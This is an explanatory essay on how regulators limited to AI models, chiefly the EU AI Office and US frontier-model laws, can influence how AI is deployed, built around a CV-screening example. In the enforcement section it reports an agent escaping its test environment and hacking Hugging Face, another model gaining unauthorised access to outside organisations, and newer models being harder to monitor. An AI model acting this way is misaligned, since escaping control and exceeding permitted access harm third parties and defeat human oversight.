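# How far regulators limited to AI models can shape the way AI is deployed

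## Models, systems, uses and the decisions that make up deployment

Some AI regulators have authority over AI models and the firms that train them, but little or none over the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. They can require a developer to test a model, document it, or meet certain conditions before releasing it. In the European Union, such rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Most people, though, encounter AI in a form chosen by someone other than the developer, such as a bank's credit score or an employer's shortlist. How much a regulator limited to models can influence these outcomes depends on the steps between developing a model and using it in ways that affect people, and on who makes the decisions at each step.

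### From a model to a use

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The model's architecture specifies how to use these numbers to calculate an output from an input. To use the model, someone has to load it onto a computer and give it a way to receive text or images and return results. The EU AI Act, the Union's main AI law, uses this step to distinguish models from systems. According to a recital that the European Commission quotes in its guidance, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

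Most commercial systems contain much more than an interface. The builder usually writes a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the software places before every user's input. A retrieval component may look up documents and add them to that input, and filters may block certain requests or answers. Tools connect the model's output to other software, so that the system can send an email or change a record. AI agents act on their surroundings as well as answering questions. The Commission's guidance treats them as ordinary systems for legal purposes, typically with a general-purpose model inside.

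A system then needs a use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards et al., 2025) distinguishes the model from the specific problem someone wants to solve with it, and both from the context, which includes who works with the output and where it goes next. An occasional false summary hardly matters to someone summarising a film review at home, but it may matter a great deal to someone summarising a legal contract, even though the model's error rate is the same.

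Suppose a company sells CV-screening software. Instead of training its own model, it pays a developer for access to a general-purpose one. It writes a system prompt telling the model to compare each CV with the job description, converts the answer into a score, and shows recruiters a ranked list. A retail chain buys the product and uses it to choose whom to interview. The company is a downstream firm, and the retail chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. Real businesses work in much the same way. OpenAI describes how the job site Indeed fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models (trained them further for its own task) to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them.

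Small changes in the use can matter more to the law than the choice of model. According to the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is "high-risk", the AI Act's category for uses that carry heavy duties. A tool that merely organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database is exempt, and one that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the category altogether. A single model could run all of them, and nobody could tell from its weights which one it was running. (The duties for high-risk employment tools are also not yet in application: the National Law Review reports that the EU has moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027.)

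### Where the model ends

The distinction between a model and a system is hard to apply in practice. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They trace much of the difficulty to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose wording many regulators borrowed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, roughly a map that the rest of the system uses. By 2024 its definition covered the component that produces the output. That suits a modern language model better, but it leaves open how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the component.

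Under their own test, something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They add the architecture because parameters cannot produce an output without it. The model therefore includes the weights and any adapter, which is a small set of extra trained parameters that a firm attaches to an existing model to change its behaviour. The test excludes the system prompt, the retrieval database and the "temperature" setting that controls how varied the answers are.

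Filters are hard to classify because some consist of hand-written rules and others are trained classifiers. Sun and colleagues' test therefore counts some filters as part of the model, although elsewhere their paper classes output filters as part of the system. The test also sorts components by how they were made rather than by what they do. If the CV-screening firm rewrites its system prompt to favour candidates without career breaks, the model is unchanged, but if it trains an adapter with the same effect on applicants, the model has changed and the firm may have taken on a developer's duties.

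Companies' labels do not settle the distinction between models and systems either. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, as the products grew to include more than the model. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

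Courts and regulators have had to decide whether to treat a problem as one with the model or with the service built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the model could already write such text and that their app only gave users access to that ability. The court held them responsible after examining how they had modified the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, but part of its complaint concerned the model, which OpenAI had trained on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user controls, but did not say publicly whether it had removed the data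 it had already trained on.

Sun and colleagues consider the boundary between model and system useful so long as it helps to ensure that some identifiable party carries each duty. They argue that a developer that sells a model bundled with other components, such as filters and instructions, should keep its duties as a model provider. That seems right. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists input and output filtering and staged access among the safety measures a model's provider can take, although neither is technically part of the model. A regulator of models can therefore regulate some parts of a system, provided that the developer controls them.

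### Four decisions and who takes them

Deployment is better understood as four decisions than as a single event. They are whether to release a model at all, who gets access and by what route, what they use it for, and what safeguards and human supervision apply. In the CV-screening case, these decisions are as follows.

| Decision | Developer | CV-screening firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Decides whether the model becomes available | Decides whether to launch its product | No part in it |
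| Access | Chooses the route and the customers | Chooses which employers can buy | Chooses which staff get accounts |
| Purpose | Can exclude purposes by contract | Chooses hiring, and ranking in particular | Chooses the vacancies and what a low score leads to |
| Safeguards and supervision | Trains the model to refuse some requests; may filter and monitor | Writes the instructions; designs the score, logs and override | Decides who checks the rankings and how carefully |

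Releasing the model is the only decision that the developer makes alone. Its influence over the others depends heavily on how others access the model. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. The screening firm sends each CV to those servers over the internet and receives an answer, so the developer can monitor the traffic and cut the firm off. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run without the developer. If the screening firm uses an open-weight model, it can retrain the model or remove its refusals, and the developer may never learn that the firm exists.

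EU law already takes account of how much control a provider keeps after release. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) attributes the lighter duties on some open models to the provider's loss of control after release, which makes it impractical to hold the original provider to certain obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, makes a similar allowance in its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Its recitals suggest that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could follow up cases of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributed the system, including whether it was released as open source.

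Purpose is harder to assign than the table implies. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. For the CV product, that provider is the screening firm. But many developers also sell a general assistant and advertise it for recruitment, among other uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as in effect presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded them. On that reading, a line in the terms of service may not be enough. If the final text keeps this presumption, a developer that advertises its assistant to recruiters will have made part of the decision about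 purpose, even if its contract disclaims that use.

The party that designs supervision is rarely the party that carries it out. In the Commission's example of a CV-ranking tool, recruiters are free to override the ranking, but the scores are a primary input to their decisions, and the tool counts as high-risk. The screening firm can build an override button, but the retail chain determines whether a recruiter with four hundred applications to review in an afternoon ever uses it.

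The same organisation can also appear in several columns. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house from those that call another company's model and those that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. An employer that trained its own model and used it to screen applicants would make all four decisions, but a regulator of models would still have authority over it only as a developer.

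### What a regulator of models can do

A regulator is limited to model-level measures when the law lets it address only developers, and only about their models: how they test and document them, on what terms they release them, and what protections they maintain around them. It cannot tell the screening firm to abandon its score or the retail chain to have a person read every rejected CV. Those would be use-level measures, and they fall to whoever enforces employment law, discrimination law or the rules on high-risk systems. (The EU AI Act divides these powers between the Commission and national authorities.)

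The limit restricts whom the regulator may command and about what, but the regulator can still make a developer think about use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the AI Act, notes that providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must consider how others might foreseeably build those models into systems, including agents. However, that duty covers only risks that stem from a model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant effect across the EU market, so a single screening product that treats some applicants unfairly would probably not qualify.

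A regulator can influence a deployment decision in four ways. It can dictate the decision, for example by forbidding a release. It can attach conditions, such as requiring certain tests before release, while leaving the developer free not to release the model at all. It can change what the decision-maker knows. For example, if a developer has to share test results with its customers, the screening firm can compare two models before building on either. Finally, it can change what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, through fines, liability or lost business. A developer that fears being blamed for biased hiring might refuse recruitment customers even if no rule requires it to.

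These tools overlap in practice, since a fine for skipping a required test gives firms a financial reason to meet the condition. They are worth distinguishing because they differ in which firms they can reach. An order or a condition binds the party the regulator can lawfully address, and reaches others only if that party passes it on, usually by contract. Information and incentives can reach firms that the regulator has no power over, but those firms may ignore them. Brown's framework for dividing responsibility relies on both kinds, and he wants regulators to require that critical information flow along the supply chain, so that those further down can learn about a model and report problems back.

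The usual tools of such a regulator are release conditions, compute thresholds and evaluations. A release condition is a requirement the developer must meet before or while making a model available. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply; Teichmann cites the EU's figure of 10^25 for its heaviest tier. Such a threshold selects models by the scale of their training, regardless of use, so it covers a very large model that only summarises film reviews but not a small one that sorts every job application to a national retailer.

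An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports one that bears on the CV example. The researchers had fourteen language models screen matched job applicants of different race, using more than 24,000 paired postings per model, and tested thirteen of the models for gender as well. The older pattern favoured white candidates, but every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black candidates, of between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex.

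So the screening firm's choice of model can change who gets through, and even reverse the direction of the bias, without the retail chain changing anything. This is a strong case for testing models, but the test worked because the researchers had a use in mind. Piorkowski and colleagues observe that most benchmarks take little account of how anyone will use the model, and a general fairness score might have missed the reversal. Even a hiring test run by the developer would leave out the screening firm's prompt and scoring, and the cut-off below which the retail chain stops reading applications.

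## What the European Union's model regulator can and cannot order

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these models' providers and enforce their duties, and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A national authority that suspects a provider of breaking these rules can ask the Commission to step in, but cannot enforce them itself. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

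### Questions, tests, recalls and fines

The Office's mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can also prompt a request if it needs information for its own work.

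The Office can test a model on two grounds, after consulting a board of national representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether any general-purpose model complies with the rules if its earlier questions have not produced enough information. For models in the Act's most heavily regulated tier, it can also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as major cyberattacks or loss of human control. This second ground does not require an earlier round of questions, and is intended particularly for use after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

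In July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed procedures for these tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If it brings in outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with that provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months.

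The Office can go on to demand changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may "request" from a provider where this is necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU;
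- restriction of the model's availability on the market, or its withdrawal or recall.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A request to reduce risk requires an evaluation first, but the article sets no specific condition for withdrawal, a much harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal. Negotiation may keep a dispute out of court, since the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests anything. If the provider of a model in the most heavily regulated tier offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases in which companies change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding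 against them.

Under the July procedures, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law, meaning one that looks sound before a full investigation.

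The European Commission can back all of these powers with fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission can fine a provider that, deliberately or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules, mishandles a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for models when a provider withholds information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

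All of these powers apply only to the model's provider, which in the CV-screening example is the developer. The Office could ask the developer how it monitors its customers' use of the model, but it could not use Article 91 to obtain the screening firm's system prompt or the retail chain's rejection rates. If the Office made the developer withdraw the model, the screening firm might lose its product and the retail chain its rankings, but every other customer might also lose what it used the model for, even if that use was harmless.

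The screening firm can at least complain to the Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, firms that build a general-purpose model into their own systems have this right. A well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. The retail chain, which only uses the finished product, does not have this particular right.

### When the developer also makes the product

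The Office's authority extends beyond models to products that developers build on their own models. The European Union rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act in July 2026 through a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office is now exclusively responsible for AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the model and the system, or if the two providers belong to the same "undertaking" (roughly, the same corporate group). The Office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, the services with the heaviest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, regardless of who trained the model.

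Other authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even if one company makes both the model and the system. These are systems related to products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure; high-risk systems for the administration of justice; and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. A bank that built a credit-scoring system on a model it had trained itself would therefore normally answer to its financial supervisor for that system. The EU's own institutions answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

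Hiring is not among the exceptions, so the CV-screening example works out as follows.

| What needs supervising | One firm makes the model and the CV product | A screening firm uses another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI Office | AI Office |
| The CV-screening product | AI Office | National authority |
| The retail chain's use of the product | National authority | National authority |

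Which regulator oversees a screening product depends on whether the firm that makes it also makes the underlying model, even though the product might treat applicants identically either way. If one firm makes both, the Office can examine the score, the instructions to the model and the button that lets a recruiter override a ranking. If the screening firm buys access to another firm's model, a national authority examines all of these, though it may still need the Office's help to get information about the model.

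Neither arrangement gives the Office authority over an ordinary employer. Article 75 extends its exclusive competence to deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. The Office could supervise how a developer used its product to screen applicants for its own jobs, or how a retail chain in the developer's group used it, but not how an independent chain used the same software after buying it. If the independent chain's recruiters instead pasted CVs into the developer's general assistant, the Office would supervise the assistant and the national authority would supervise the chain.

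Under the Commission's guidance, a firm that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training computation generally becomes the provider of the modified model. A screening firm that did this would provide both the model and the product, which on a literal reading of Article 75 would put the product under the AI Office's supervision.

The Office also has more intrusive powers over these systems than over models. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, where it can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for such inspections for models. The Office can also order a company to explain its AI system and keep relevant data. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can formally investigate the system's provider, or a deployer within the limits of Article 75.

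National authorities can ask the Office to look into a system it supervises. They have to identify the company, describe the facts and explain why they suspect a breach. The Office then has up to four months to say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. An authority that supervises an employer can therefore report a fault in a developer's product but can't make the developer correct it, because only the Office has authority over the developer.

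### The model rules came first

The Office can already enforce the rules for models, but the most important rules for their use have not yet started. Its powers over models and its exclusive competence over developers' own systems both took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products with their own safety legislation begin on 2 August 2028. The European Union delayed these duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

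As a result, the Office can question a developer about its model today, but nobody can yet enforce the Act's high-risk requirements against the CV-screening product, even if the developer makes the product itself and the Office is its only supervisor. The requirement that certain deployers assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it also starts in December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for this assessment in November 2026.

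The gap could last longer for existing products. A provider that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new duties start can keep selling units of the same type without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. A CV-screening product launched in 2026 might therefore be exempt for some time after December 2027, although few products are likely to stay exempt indefinitely because software firms change them often.

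Some rules on use already apply. National authorities began enforcing parts of the Act in August 2026, alongside the Office, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Chatbots now have to identify themselves as automated, for example, and deepfakes need a label. Discrimination and employment law also bind the retail chain whatever software it uses. But member states were slow to set up their part of the Act's own enforcement system. Each had to name its authorities and a single contact point by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27.

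### The first four months of enforcement

Until August 2026 the Office had to rely on what developers chose to show it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had met officials four or five times about its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had caused alarm, but the Commission had not obtained access.

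The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Article 91 obliges model providers to supply the requested information. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that a reply was optional, as it is when the Office makes a "simple request" about an AI system under Article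 75a.

The Office has no authority over deployers, so it cannot ask thousands of businesses what they do with a model. It can still learn about deployment through the questions on monitoring, by asking the developer what it knows about those businesses. What the Office learns this way depends on how closely the developer watches its customers.

Two incidents from the summer then drew scrutiny to the developers themselves. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public.

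Accounts of what the Office did next differ slightly. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to that report, as relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later suggested that the first requests had been more general. She told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered those requests, and that the previous Friday the Office had sent them specific questions about the incidents.

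Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

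The Office has so far done little more than ask questions, although several news outlets have called this an investigation. Opening proceedings that could lead to a fine requires a separate decision, and in Lisbon Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of formal proceedings, an Article 92 evaluation or a fine under the model rules.

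This is too short a period to conclude that the Office is reluctant to act. Christoph points to the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, under which it opened proceedings against the social network X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Some campaigners want the Office to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter from three organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, that urges the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

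In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its generative AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. It acted under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act already gave it authority over the service through which the images reached people.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The hacking incidents also exposed a dispute over when the Office's authority begins. Under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that a model still in testing is not on the market, and that the Act's research exemption therefore puts the incidents outside the Office's authority.

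A Commission official said the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during the testing phase, Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But the official said the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That answer makes practical sense, since it would be strange for a developer to have duties towards the public when it releases a model carefully but none when the model escapes and attacks another company. But it is harder to reconcile with the wording of Article 2, because a company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

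The Office may be able to obtain information without resolving the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and the Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models, which could reasonably include some questions about test environments. Fining either company for the escape itself would be much harder unless the Commission could show that the Act applied to the escaped model. If the lawyers are right, a developer could run a powerful model internally for months without the Office having any authority over it.

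### Staff and resources

The Office has few people for this much work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In the same answer, she said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

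Christoph considers this inadequate and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is not neutral on the question, since it is one of the organisations behind the open letter calling for tougher enforcement. But its target covers model supervision alone, whereas the Office's current total of 140 also includes people working on matters such as innovation policy. Christoph adds that the Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more staff and with experience from competition cases.

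The AI Omnibus has since added to the Office's work. Besides supervising developers' own systems, the Office must arrange checks on those high-risk systems that need outside assessment before they go on sale. Independent testing bodies will carry out the assessments at the provider's expense, and national authorities can conduct inspections on the Office's behalf. If a company breaks the rules for these systems, the Office can also recover its enforcement costs from that company. The Office still needs specialists who can judge a developer's answers about a new model. The AI Omnibus urges the Commission to give it enough permanent technical staff, but leaves the money to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

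## The American line between developing AI and using it

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Office. The binding rules for its most powerful models come from a few states, and many other state laws deal with AI in hiring, chatbots and other uses. The main dispute in Congress is over which of these laws a federal statute should displace, or "preempt". Under a draft bill published in June 2026, federal law would cover the development of AI models, and states could go on regulating their use. This division would determine whether some state rules could exist, while the EU's mostly determines which regulator enforces a rule.

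### What three states already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for its most strictly regulated tier. California's law has applied since January 2026.

The laws impose two main duties before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the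 results of risk assessments.

These are duties to disclose, and a developer can meet them without revealing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more under SB 53.

The laws differ more in what happens after release. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires independent audits of the largest developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

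Very little of this concerns how models are used, except for the developer's own internal use. The developer must state its model's intended uses but is free to choose them. In the CV-screening example, none of the three laws would impose any duties on the screening firm or the retail chain. A biased shortlist is also very different from the catastrophes these laws address, which involve deaths, serious injuries or major property damage.

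### The split proposed in June

The draft, called the Great American AI Act, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Less than a year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new draft was narrower than the moratorium and would have stopped states, for three years, from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

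The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment: setting objectives for training, training and fine-tuning the model, and evaluating whether it is ready for release. It uses "deploy" in the unusual sense of making a model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software, so the developer deploys the model, not the retail chain. According to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay defending the preemption clause, states could still regulate anything that happens on or after deployment, including the sale and use of products that contain a model. General laws, such as those on discrimination, would also still apply.

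The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) divides the state laws affected by the draft bill into two groups. The bill would "federalize" the three frontier laws, replacing them with similar national duties that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated content. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

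The national duties would be similar to the states', with stronger auditing. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a risk framework, and hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. All frontier developers would have to publish a report at or before each release and disclose serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

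Bullock, who researches AI law, considers this the best federal framework yet proposed. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and he expects this to reward the least demanding auditors. A federal agency could write rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and enforce them by revoking licences. He still concludes that the draft would do more harm than good, because he thinks its preemption clause would displace far more than the three frontier laws.

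### A sweeping clause or a narrow one

Bullock's argument begins with the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. It is narrower than "relating to", which courts have read very broadly. But he thinks it is broader than the wording of the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, which preempts only state laws that expressly regulate the subject. He therefore expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording.

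Bullock's main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, but California banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. If such bans were allowed, states could get around the federal law by regulating sales. Bullock argues that, by the same reasoning, a state law on AI use would probably be preempted if the only realistic way to comply were to change how developers train their models.

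On this basis, he expects the draft to preempt a Texas law against developing AI for certain harmful purposes, Colorado's new law on automated decisions and some California privacy rules, as well as AB 2013. He is unsure about state laws on chatbots and child safety. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the technology and its risks grow.

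*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of parameter values or weights, and treats the systems built around it separately. People and firms build hundreds of thousands of AI systems every year, and probably millions, but only a few companies train frontier models. State laws often call both groups "developers". Most of the developers covered by Colorado's law build decision-making tools without training a model, so the essay considers the draft very unlikely to preempt the whole law. It accepts that AB 2013's training-data rules and a California privacy rule on training automated tools arguably regulate model development.

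The reply is convincing about Colorado, because the CV-screening firm would be building a system, not a model, and a state could still regulate it. But the missing word weakens Bullock's main argument less, because a rule that forces a developer to change a model's weights affects *model* development under any definition. According to the essay, courts might apply a test based on effects, though such a rule probably wouldn't count as "specifically" regulating models. Its stronger answer is that few state laws would fail the test, since companies can usually comply by changing something else in the system.

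The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison partly supports both positions. It finds that the clause is much narrower than the failed moratorium, but that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. Some rules on AI in employment, for instance, require documentation or risk assessments before anyone uses the system. A rule for a particular use can therefore partly regulate the model itself. Companies would have reason to exploit this unclear boundary, and 203 state lawmakers warned in June that the industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

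### Four hard cases

Suppose a state forbids employers to use screening software that disadvantages applicants of one race, and the model inside a CV-screening product does that. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nobody can fix discrimination at the application level, so protecting workers inevitably means regulating how models are trained.

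The state's rule would amount to a training requirement only if no available model could pass, and even then employers could go back to reading CVs themselves. The hiring experiment with fourteen models found large differences between older and newer ones, so the screening firm might solve the problem by switching models. The retail chain could also stop using the rankings. A ban on AI in employment, which ARI calls blunt and unlikely, would still be a rule on use.

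The screening firm could also correct the bias by training an adapter. The draft counts fine-tuning as development, so the same state rule might look like regulation of use if the firm rewrote its prompt and regulation of development if it trained the adapter. ARI has a better point about evidence. The developer may be the only one with the records that explain why a model treats applicants differently, and a state law requiring developers to keep training records for hiring cases would be much more vulnerable than the ban on biased software.

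Watermarking is harder to classify because a company can either label an image file after the model has produced it, which requires no training, or train the model to put a hidden mark in the image itself. SB 942 applies to AI companies with more than a million monthly users, so it concerns services already in use, and most of it should survive on the narrow reading. Yet Trahan's office lists the law as partly preempted, without explaining which part, and says voluntary federal standards would replace mandatory ones. A sponsor of the draft evidently thought it would preempt more than the narrow reading suggests.

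Whether a state chatbot law regulates the development or the use of AI depends mostly on its wording. ARI argues that developers can comply with a ban on chatbots capable of encouraging suicide only by training their models differently. But Idaho's chatbot law requires disclosures, procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and protections for minors. As the reply to Bullock points out, an operator can meet these duties with filters, instructions, parental controls and human review. The law also explicitly does not make a model's developer liable for violations by another company that runs a chatbot on the model. Requiring a procedure clearly regulates the service, whereas banning a capability comes much closer to regulating training, because a filter can block harmful answers without removing the model's ability to produce them.

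The Texas law is a mixed case. It forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, but the state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

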